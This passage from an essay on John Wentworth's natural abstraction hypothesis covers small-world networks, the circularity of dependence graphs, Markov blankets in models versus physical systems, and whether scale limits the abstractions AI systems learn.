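A few long links are a problem for locality because they leave few things many steps apart. If a million people form a circle and each is in touch with the ten nearest, two people picked at random are 50,000 steps apart on average. If everyone instead has ten contacts chosen at random, the average is about six. Real networks are somewhere in between, but Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz showed in 1998 that replacing a small fraction of local links with random ones makes most paths short. In 2016 Facebook calculated that its 1.6 billion users were on average fewer than five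 links apart.

Both of Wentworth's theorems are much less useful in such a network. The Telephone Theorem needs a long chain of blankets, and here the chain has only about six. At a separation of six steps, the Lightcone Theorem covers only three rounds of updating.

In the random network, a blanket can also be much larger than the region it encloses. About 900 people are within three steps of any given person, counting that person, and the blanket around them is the roughly 7,300 people exactly four steps away. In a cubic grid, by contrast, a large region contains far more variables than its blanket does. The random network is sparse, with only ten contacts per person, so sparseness alone does not guarantee small blankets.

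The reply is circular if the graph is built from the dependence it is supposed to explain. If an analyst calls two variables neighbours whenever they share a lot of information, then by definition distant variables share little information directly, and no observation could show otherwise. The reply is also circular if the nodes are already people, firms and prices, because the hypothesis is meant to explain why minds use those variables.

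To avoid this circularity, the edges have to come from something other than the correlations, such as an intervention. The first lasting transatlantic telegraph cable, opened in 1866, was one such intervention. Before then, news crossed the ocean by steamship in about ten days. The economist Claudia Steinwender compared cotton prices in New York and Liverpool before and after the cable opened, and found that the gap between them became smaller and steadier. The distance between the cities had not changed, so this is good evidence that the cable added an edge. The path lengths and blanket sizes in a graph built from such evidence are open questions, so the locality premise could turn out to be false.

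### Blankets in the model and in the world

Even a well-tested graph describes only a particular set of variables, so a Markov blanket in the graph may not be one in the physical system. In a model of a house with three variables, the temperatures outdoors, in the thick outer wall and indoors, the wall is a Markov blanket between the house and the weather. But suppose the boiler downloads a forecast and starts heating before a cold night. The indoor temperature then also depends on the weather through the forecast, which bypasses the wall, so the wall is not a blanket in the actual house.

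Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a general version of this criticism in 2022, directed at the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who uses Markov blankets to describe the boundary between an organism and its environment. In a statistical model, a Markov blanket is a tool for working out which variables an analyst can ignore. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that calling it a real boundary in the world takes further assumptions that the mathematics does not supply.

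Wentworth's blankets in spacetime are less exposed to this criticism, because he derives them from physical interactions. He has also described a way to test them. He thinks scientists look for sets of variables that make an experiment reproducible, so that once those variables are fixed, the result does not depend on what happens elsewhere. An experimenter who controlled only the wall's temperature would get different results on days with different forecasts, and would discover that a variable was missing. The house causes such failures, not the model, so the choice of blanket is more than a matter of taste. But a successful test shows only that nothing outside the blanket made a noticeable difference under the conditions tested.

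A critic of the hypothesis argued in 2026 that such choices of condition and precision shape even the data that AI systems learn from. On this view, the systems come to resemble one another because they learn from the human-scale world as human instruments and theories record it. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures to the training data would not change this, since people chose what to measure and how finely. The critic also doubts that descriptions at different scales fit together into one. Berry's paper gives a simple example of this difficulty. Two equal beams of light that overlap produce bright and dark stripes, and shortening the wavelength towards zero makes the stripes finer but never removes them. The everyday rule that two candles are twice as bright as one holds only after averaging over the stripes, which any ordinary detector does.

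Berry himself draws a milder conclusion, that the sciences are compatible and researchers can work out the links between them in detail. The averaging is also less particular to humans than the critic suggests, because any detector much wider than the stripes gives the same total brightness.

Wentworth accepts that minds with different needs will use different abstractions. People who live near the equator, for example, may have no concept of snow. But he expects the available abstractions to be distinct enough that any two minds with a concept of snow will mean the same thing by it. If so, scale could affect which concepts a mind picks without affecting which ones exist. The gas example partly supports this view. Over a few nanoseconds, an observer who could track single molecules would find their positions more useful than the temperature, but over a second any observer would need the temperature.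 The market example supports it less, because traders respond to the summaries themselves, and a new cable or price index can change which summaries are worth having.
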